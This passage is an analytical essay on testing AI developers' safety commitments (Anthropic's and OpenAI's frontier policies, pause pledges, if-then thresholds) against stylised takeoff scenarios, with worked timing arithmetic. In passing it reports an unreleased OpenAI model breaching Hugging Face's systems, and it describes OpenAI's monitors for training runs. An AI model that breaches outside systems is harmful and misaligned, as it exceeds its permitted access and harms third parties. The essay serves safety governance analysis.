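# Testing AI developers' safety commitments against stylised takeoff scenarios

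## What safety commitments, takeoff and scenarios are

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take, or refrain from, a stated action for the sake of safety. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made such promises. The most important are conditional promises to have protections ready, or to hold a system back, if the system proves capable of something dangerous. Past conduct is little evidence of whether a company could keep these promises, because the hardest conditions have not yet arisen. Another approach is to write a few simplified accounts of how AI progress might speed up, known as stylised takeoff scenarios, and work out what the company would have to do in each, and by when. A promise that is easy to keep if progress takes years may be impossible to keep if the same progress takes weeks.

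### If-then commitments and frontier safety policies

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated measures will be in place. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) includes a promise to delay deployment, or development itself, if the developer needs time to get the measures ready, which gives the commitment its force. The capability level at which the promise requires action is the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire".

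His worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the coaching gives them a substantial chance of success (he suggests more than 10 percent). The developer could offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It could keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer unable to meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it.

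Two people can support this promise while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Someone who expects the capability next year expects real protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the developer to run some tests and do little more. They need to agree only on what should follow if the capability does arrive. Karnofsky has a stake in the idea. He discloses that he helped to develop it in 2023, is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

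Karnofsky's argument is stronger on why people might adopt such a promise than on whether it would be enough. The conditional form was meant to set aside the dispute about timing, but supporters who agree on the "if" and the "then" may still disagree about how fast progress will be, and so how much time the developer will have between them. Karnofsky partly concedes this. He writes that if progress is fast enough to bring extremely dangerous capabilities within a few years, one should not assume that these commitments will have matured enough to contain the risk.

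Governments gave safety commitments a common text in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliges each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it will do if it reaches them. Signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a developer's model has breached a threshold, which is necessary for testing whether the developer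 has kept its promise.

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out a developer's commitments on severe risks and is now usually called a frontier safety policy. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve of them in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the publishers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four companies had by then joined the original sixteen signatories, so eight of the twenty had no policy, the same number that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. Two of the eight had published related documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung issued a framework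 for AI that runs on devices.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that it places less of a burden on smaller companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026.

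All twelve policies describe safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. According to METR's list of the threats each developer covers, six of the twelve mention AI that automates AI research. Those six matter most here, as the next part explains.

There is reason to doubt how firmly these commitments bind developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and gave them a median score of about 18 percent. It criticised commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. The Future of Life Institute alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on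 what competitors do. Karnofsky anticipated this kind of condition in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause in case a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards, so any test of a commitment has to specify the version.

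### Takeoff, and why its speed matters to a promise

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, though writers define its beginning and end differently. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to superintelligence, AI far beyond them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both end points hard to define precisely. She observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind, so the takeoff they describe looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

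She proposes to measure takeoff by its effects on the physical world. Her baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past twenty years or so. She then asks how many years of progress at that rate these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all their intellectual work. On the fast view, they would soon make centuries of progress a year. On the slow view, the world would still become unrecognisable, but over years, because the machines that make chips and power stations would also have to be automated. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding research up modestly or merely keeping it from stagnating. Other writers measure takeoff by economic output.

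The choice of measure affects what a developer would notice. On Cotra's fast view, AI systems improve beyond recognition within months while physical technology hardly changes, and rapid physical progress comes only afterwards. Someone tracking batteries and rockets would see little change during the months when a safety commitment was needed. A measure of progress in AI itself is therefore more useful for testing developers' commitments. Following the form of Cotra's question, takeoff speed can be defined as the number of years of AI progress, at the 2025 pace, that developers make in one calendar year.

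AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, could push that number up. Normally, people find the improvements, and the number of capable people grows slowly. Once AI systems do a large share of the work, a better model adds research capacity by being more capable, cheaper to run or available in more copies, which helps produce the next model sooner. This loop may not lead to runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need computing power, which even very capable researchers cannot expand quickly. Progress accelerates only if the gain in research capacity from each round outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Cotra's fast and slow views differ on this point, since on the slow view software alone cannot sustain the loop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International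 AI Safety Report 2026*, accordingly treat dramatic acceleration as one of several plausible outcomes.

Now put this beside an if-then commitment. The developer trains a model, tests it, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and then completes whatever safeguards the promise requires. Every step takes calendar time. Meanwhile the developer, or a rival, is moving on. The time available is the time between a model's crossing the threshold and its reaching the level at which harm becomes possible, and at a steady pace it follows from a simple division:

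time available = (progress from threshold to harm, in years at the 2025 pace) ÷ (takeoff speed)

Suppose, for illustration, that harm lies one year of 2025-pace progress beyond the threshold. The developer then has twelve months at a takeoff speed of one, about five weeks at a speed of ten, and twelve days at thirty. If testing and safeguards together take three months, the developer can keep the promise in time only up to a speed of four. Dividing by a fixed speed overstates the time available if, as is likely in a takeoff, the speed rises while the work is going on.

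Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests indicate that a model is close to the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it. But the buffer is measured in capability, so it lasts fewer weeks as progress speeds up, and testing is hard to shorten to fit. The most informative experiments, in which people attempt tasks with and without a model's help, are slow and costly, so a hurried developer would rely on quicker tests that only approximate them.

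A second difficulty is that many safeguards are not due until a company releases a model to the public. If AI R&D automation drives the takeoff, the model that matters is already helping to build its successor inside the company before any release. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, partly addresses this: models at its "High" level need security controls during development and further safeguards before deployment, while models at its "Critical" level need safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release them. Even so, the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before such use becomes widespread. A developer could go further and promise a waiting period, a fixed time during which it may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. That would secure calendar time directly, but the faster its rivals moved, the greater the developer's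 disadvantage would be.

### What a scenario is, and what it is easily confused with

A scenario describes one way events could unfold and states its assumptions. A stylised scenario keeps only a few chosen features, such as how fast progress goes and what holds it back, and its writers do not present it as a prediction. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, AI progress could slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In their summary, they call all of these plausible and do not rank them. Other groups, such as the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have written more detailed scenarios.

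A forecast is a statement of what someone expects, with a stated or implied probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses one example, a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Events will show whether those researchers were right, but they cannot refute a stylised scenario in the same way, because nobody claimed that the scenario would happen. A critic has to argue that it is incoherent, impossible or useless. Some readers have treated *AI 2027*, a dated narrative of takeoff from 2025, as a forecast, and others have treated it as a scenario.

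A model projection is the result of putting assumptions into a set of equations. One example is GATE, a model built by the research institute Epoch AI, which Cotra cites as measuring takeoff by economic output. A user chooses assumptions about such things as investment and computing power, and the model calculates a path for the economy. This path is a forecast only if someone vouches for the assumptions, although its numerical precision makes it look like one regardless.

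Testing a commitment against a scenario is also different from testing a model for safety. In a safety test, researchers examine a system that exists. Anthropic, for example, ran trials of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in 2025 to judge how far access to it would help novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. When researchers test a commitment, they examine whether the conditions in the company's promise would be met, whether its steps would fit into the time available, and who would have to decide. They use no model, or at most an imagined one. A model may pass every safety test even though its developer's promise is unworkable, and the reverse can also happen.

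Finally, a scenario is a setting in which to see what a safety commitment would require, not a recommended plan. Someone who writes a scenario in which a developer pauses for six months, or races ahead, is not recommending either. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, do recommend that governments decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research.

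### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Non-predictive scenarios like these predate their use for AI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, wrote about war between two nuclear powers. No such war had happened, so he could not calculate a frequency from past cases. Instead, he worked through hypothetical sequences of moves, which he called "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener explained that the purpose of a scenario is to direct attention to causes and to the points where someone has to make a decision.

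Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. Oil planners were used to extrapolating steady growth in supply. Wack wanted to change what managers took for granted, so he and his colleagues compared several contrasting scenarios, including some in which the producing countries restricted output and prices jumped. Shell's managers had therefore at least thought about such a shock before the 1973 embargo. It is hard to establish how much this helped the company, because the best-known account is Wack's own, in two 1985 articles. A test of AI commitments can use Kahn's habit of following one sequence step by step to find where a decision falls due, and Wack's habit of comparing several futures so that a plan does not rest on the most comfortable one.

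One reason to use scenarios for AI is that forecasts vary widely. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues cite is thirteen years earlier than the median of a similar survey from the year before, and the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Meanwhile, developers keep building, and according to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 AI systems had crossed thresholds that the companies themselves considered too consequential for release without strong restrictions. For a company, waiting for agreement about takeoff speed is in effect a decision about how to test its models and how many security staff to hire.

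Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare the problem with military planning. (Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Defence planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare a response anyway. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding. The RAND researchers add that preparing for harder cases often yields tools that also work in easier ones. This is truer of some measures than others. Strong security around model weights is useful at almost any takeoff speed, but a long waiting period is a heavy burden on a developer if no takeoff comes, so the case for it depends more on how likely a takeoff is.

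The RAND researchers do not dismiss forecasts either. They argue that trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near future. The remaining dispute is mostly about what happens once AI systems do much of the research themselves, and a promise to measure first and act afterwards depends on that part of the future. The main worry about describing it without probabilities is that readers will supply their own, and may not notice they are doing so.

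## Stating a commitment so that it can be tested

To place a commitment in a scenario, a tester has to work out three dates from its wording: when a model crosses the threshold, when the developer finds out, and when the safeguard is ready. Six parts of the wording supply those dates or determine whether they matter, and few published commitments contain all six.

| Part | What the wording should include | What nobody can work out without it |
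|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The capability at which the promise applies | Whether the model in the scenario comes under the promise at all |
| Measurement | The test, and how often the developer runs it | How long a model could be past the threshold before anyone knew |
| Required action | What the developer will do or stop doing | Whether the developer has kept the promise |
| Time | How long the action takes, or a deadline | Whether the safeguard is ready before harm becomes possible |
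| Who decides | The person or body that must order the action, and how soon | How long a test result could sit on a desk, and who could block the action |
| Exceptions | The circumstances that release the developer | Whether the promise still holds when conditions are worst |

Three of these quantities add up:

longest delay = interval between tests + time to decide + time the action takes

If the wording omits one of these values, the tester has to choose a number, and whether the commitment passes depends on that choice. A missing threshold or an open-ended exception is a more serious problem, because a developer that does nothing in the scenario may still have kept the commitment.

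A commitment can be worded precisely enough to test. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI described how it now monitors its training runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors continuously check a model's internal activity, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A tester can put that into a scenario as a delay of about an hour between detection and pause. Commitments that cover whole models are much harder to put into a scenario.

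### Anthropic's policy and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's central pledge used to be unconditional. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

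Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the new structure. Anthropic now pledges to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

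These conditions do not cover the case in which one close competitor has weak protections, or the case in which Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but this only permits a pause, so a tester has no commitment to check. Even where the pledge applies, it may lapse too soon. If Anthropic leads by three months and the necessary security work takes six, the pledge would lapse when the lead was gone, with the work half done.

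The threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the increase and that further acceleration look likely. This doubling corresponds to a takeoff speed of about two, provided that 2025 is a fair baseline.

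Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though it includes a number, and has rewritten the definition twice since February. Version 3.0 could mean that AI had doubled the rate of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Version 3.4 then excluded the case in which AI speeds research up dramatically but overall progress stays level or slows because of other obstacles.

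This difficulty arose in practice in November 2026. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A hostile commentary, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. Careful readers could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at double, because METR looked at one kind of task, while the threshold concerns capabilities in aggregate. METR also compared the rate with that of a year earlier, when AI may already have been contributing, whereas Anthropic's baseline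 is progress without much help from AI.

Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for reports but not for tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start at that determination, so the deadline doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to reach it.

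Earlier versions did set a fixed interval between tests. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of updates that it finished one round of tests under the original policy three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that hurried tests are worse. Outsiders could recognise the three-day overrun as a breach only because the policy set a deadline. The extension may well have improved the tests, but it also added up to three months to the longest delay.

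The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. The policy sets no time limit for any of these decisions.

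### OpenAI's halt and its exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of these, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

For self-improvement, a model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the speed measure a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company will have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the condition is met. The first criterion could give earlier warning, but only to someone who can test whether a model meets it.

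The length of the halt is also unspecified. On a literal reading, the halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which could take a week or a year. A separate requirement then calls for safeguards during development, also without a date. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged this version clearly better than the previous one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

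OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Between those dates, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until they could meet stricter security requirements, while some that already met them continued. Whether this counts as halting further development depends on two points the clause leaves open: whether "might" was enough to start the halt, and when OpenAI had specified its standard.

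Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would wait for "as long as it takes". As a safety rule, this improves on a fixed period, which could run out before the protections are ready. But a tester still has to estimate how long the wait would be, because a longer wait lets rivals gain more ground and puts more pressure on the company to resume.

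The exception for rivals matters more. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the exception in a scenario, a tester needs to know what counts as similar protections, what evidence would show that the rival lacks them, and how far OpenAI's own requirements could fall. If several developers have such clauses, one careless release can allow a second developer to lower its protections, and the second developer's release may then meet the condition in a third developer's policy.

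OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This text may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite under way, although two weeks later the company still classified Astra under the existing framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a companion document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements. A tester's choice of document matters legally as well as analytically, because California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

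### Amodei's commitments of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive has since made promises that go beyond the company's policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. He announced two measures with specific numbers.

Under one commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) is exempt. This commitment is easier than most to model in a scenario because it specifies a duration. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every four months, the wait would take up about an eighth of the cycle, and if it finished one every month, about half. Simulations could estimate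 how much that would slow a takeoff.

Its weak part is the exception, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work but also makes the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as alignment work, and that the announcement does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of how the company used the model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could decide what counts. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to employees', but the newsletter thezvi argues that developers have not yet given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

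The other measure delays the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company intends to use the time to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is not an if-then commitment, because reaching a capability did not trigger it, and Amodei said that no particular incident did either.

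Outsiders cannot confirm the original starting date. Tech Trenches stresses this, but accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because, he says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, the "significant lead" on which Anthropic's pledge to pause depends would rarely last long.

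He also proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. A government agency would set thresholds and could block models that crossed them without corresponding safeguards. Such a law would give the decision to someone other than the developer and weaken the case for an exception for rivals, at least among the companies it covered.

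### How much vagueness do developers need?

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve policies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They recorded a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The policies' overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, and the median was 18 percent. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent.

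These figures measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company acts on it, and the scoring involves judgement. The finding on vagueness depends less on the scoring, because anyone can check it against the wording. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

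Google DeepMind's framework has some of the same gaps. Like the other eleven frameworks, it scored below 25 percent on defining the company's risk tolerance, and the assessors found that it describes no dedicated executive risk officer. Someone putting Google DeepMind into a scenario would have to guess how much remaining risk it would accept and which executive would answer for the decision.

Developers have serious reasons for flexible wording. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also gave up a promised sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold, because it could not measure one with confidence. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal to act when a model comes close to a threshold. By February 2026,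 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tests and safeguards open, but it hardly applies to how often a developer tests, who decides, or how many days they have to do so. The assessment supports this distinction. For analysing and evaluating risk, where the science is young, even the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39 percent. For governance they would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent, and the assessors suggest that companies can borrow such practices from other industries. Deadlines do have drawbacks, as Anthropic's experience with three-monthly tests shows. But a developer can publish a deadline together with a rule for extending it,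 so that it can explain a delay instead of running a worse test to finish on time.

The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. That could well happen, and it may justify an exception, but not a vague one. A developer could state what evidence about a rival would suffice, give the decision to its board, and announce when it had used the exception. Anthropic partly does this by requiring the board and the trust to approve a decision that rests largely on risks from rivals.

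Discretion can also lead to more caution than a policy requires. In November 2026, Anthropic chose a six-week delay that no clause in its policy called for. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy, and people preparing for a faster takeoff can't rely on the company to make the same choice again.

### Version A, an invented commitment

Version A is an invented commitment that has all six parts but is simple enough to follow through many scenarios. An imaginary developer tests its best model every 3 months, the same interval as in Anthropic's original policy. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer spends 6 months installing stronger security to make the model's weights harder to steal. For simplicity, the example assumes that the tests are accurate and give results at once, that the chief executive orders the work the same day, and that there are no exceptions.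 Version A does not require the developer to stop training more capable models during the work.

The longest delay is 9 months, when a model crosses the threshold just after a test, because the next test is 3 months away and the security work takes another 6. If the model crosses just before a test, the delay is 6 months, which is the shortest possible. The average is 7.5 months if the crossing is equally likely to fall at any point between tests.

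Version A therefore works whenever at least 9 months are available and fails whenever fewer than 6 are. Between those limits, the outcome depends on how soon the next test comes after the model crosses the threshold. With 7 months available, the developer finishes in time only if the model crosses the threshold during the last month before a test, which is a one-in-three chance. Otherwise, the developer finishes too late even though it did everything it promised on schedule.

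## Building the set of scenarios

Whether Version A works depends on how much time is available. Nobody knows this in advance, so a tester has to try several lengths of time, each taken from an account of AI progress that is at least coherent. Producing those accounts takes seven steps. The tester starts from the decision, lists the uncertainties that could change it, chooses a few values for each, and discards combinations of values that cannot occur together. The tester then selects a handful of the remaining combinations that make different demands on the commitment, writes each one out, and records what the set omits.

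Published sets of AI scenarios rarely start from a decision as narrow as one company's promise. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is broad because it has to serve every government department, and it encourages officials to develop narrower versions for their own fields. The invented developer is deciding whether to adopt Version A or promise something quicker. An uncertainty belongs on the list only if a different answer to it could change that choice. This clearly includes how fast models improve, but not the effect of AI on jobs, which is one of the six uncertainties in the government's set.

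This filter gives different results for different decisions. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers. According to their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, they began with 25 uncertainties that could alter major policy or investment decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. They dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, and a global economic crisis because it matters mainly through its effect on developers' ability to raise money. Removing such factors avoids counting the same uncertainty twice.

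But the researchers also dropped the two items that someone testing developers' promises would most want to keep. In one, a leading company crosses a threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections. In the other, a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The researchers thought this jump would mainly raise the risk of misalignment. They were unsure whether the company that crossed its own threshold would find a way to carry on regardless. That may be a reasonable ground for leaving the item out of a set about geopolitics, but whether the company would carry on is the main thing a test of commitments needs to examine.

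A scenario should also leave out the response being tested. The Government Office for Science assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test different policies against the same background. Similarly, a scenario for testing Version A should not include a pause by the developer that made the promise, because the test is meant to find out whether the promise would lead to one. The scenario can include rivals' behaviour, since the developer doesn't control it.

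### The uncertainties that matter most in a takeoff

Takeoff speed comes first because a faster takeoff leaves less time to act, and because people's views of what to do depend heavily on it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought there was to act. Those who believed that the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

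Values for speed are hard to derive from evidence. Bengio and colleagues say there is minimal empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own research, and that slow feedback from large experiments could hold the process back. Even the baseline is uncertain, since they cite estimates that language model algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, but the studies are consistent with anything from two to six times. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year is more direct evidence, but it covers only one company and one kind of task. Choosing speeds far enough apart to require different promises is therefore more useful than searching for the best single estimate.

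Progress may also level off, and the consequences for a commitment depend on where. If it levels off below the threshold, the promise never comes into force. If it levels off between the threshold and the harm level, the developer does the security work and the harm never becomes possible. Whether the work finished in time matters only if progress continues past the harm level. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. Bengio and colleagues compare a stall with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A set in which every scenario reaches the harm level will tend to favour the strictest promise, because it never shows a developer taking a precaution that turns out to be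 unnecessary.

The number of developers near the front matters most for promises that contain an exception for rivals. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead, and expects such a lead to leave more time for safety work and make it easier for governments to intervene. In a takeoff, a lead measured in time can change quickly. Suppose one developer is ahead by six months of progress at the 2025 pace. If both are moving at a speed of 12, the rival will reach the leader's present position in about two weeks. If the leader has accelerated to 12 and the rival is still at 1, the lead grows by eleven months of 2025-pace progress every month. A scenario therefore has to specify how far behind the rivals start and whether they accelerate too.

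Outsiders may not be able to see any of this. A developer can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Secrecy doesn't affect a promise that depends only on the developer's own tests, as Version A does, but it matters a great deal to Anthropic's pledge to pause, which depends on evidence about competitors. Secrecy could also affect how governments behave. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They worry that this would be stable only if countries could see much of what their rivals were doing. Countries probably can at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

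Finally, AI that speeds up capabilities research might speed up safety research too. If AI systems halved the time that Version A's security work takes, the longest delay would fall from 9 months to 6. Some of that work would be harder to halve, because vetting staff and replacing hardware depend on people and deliveries, and faster work would not bring the next test forward. Slow progress does not guarantee plenty of safety research either. In "Slow Burn", the most subdued of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028, the market for AI companies falls, and investment cuts hold back safety research.

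### Axes and grids

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is the two-axis method. The writer picks the two that seem most important, draws them as crossing lines, and writes a scenario for each quarter of the diagram. For example, one axis could run from a slow takeoff to a fast one, and the other from a single leading developer to several close rivals. The four scenarios are easy to explain and remember, but every other uncertainty has to stay fixed or change along with one of the two axes.

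An axis can also have more than two positions. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines two degrees of centralisation in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes to produce eight scenarios. The researchers concede that their axes are not fully independent. If training became cheaper, for example, more developers could build powerful AI, and the United States would also find it harder to dominate the field. When two axes are linked, some combinations describe futures that would be hard to reach, but the table does not distinguish them from the others. The geopolitical axis also describes who ends up with more power. That suits a study of geopolitics, but a test of a commitment should not start by assuming the outcome that the tester is trying to work out.

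Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. The writer makes a grid with a row for each uncertainty and lists its possible values. Taking one value from every row gives one combination, so the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values. For its first set, built in 2023, the Government Office for Science used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each:

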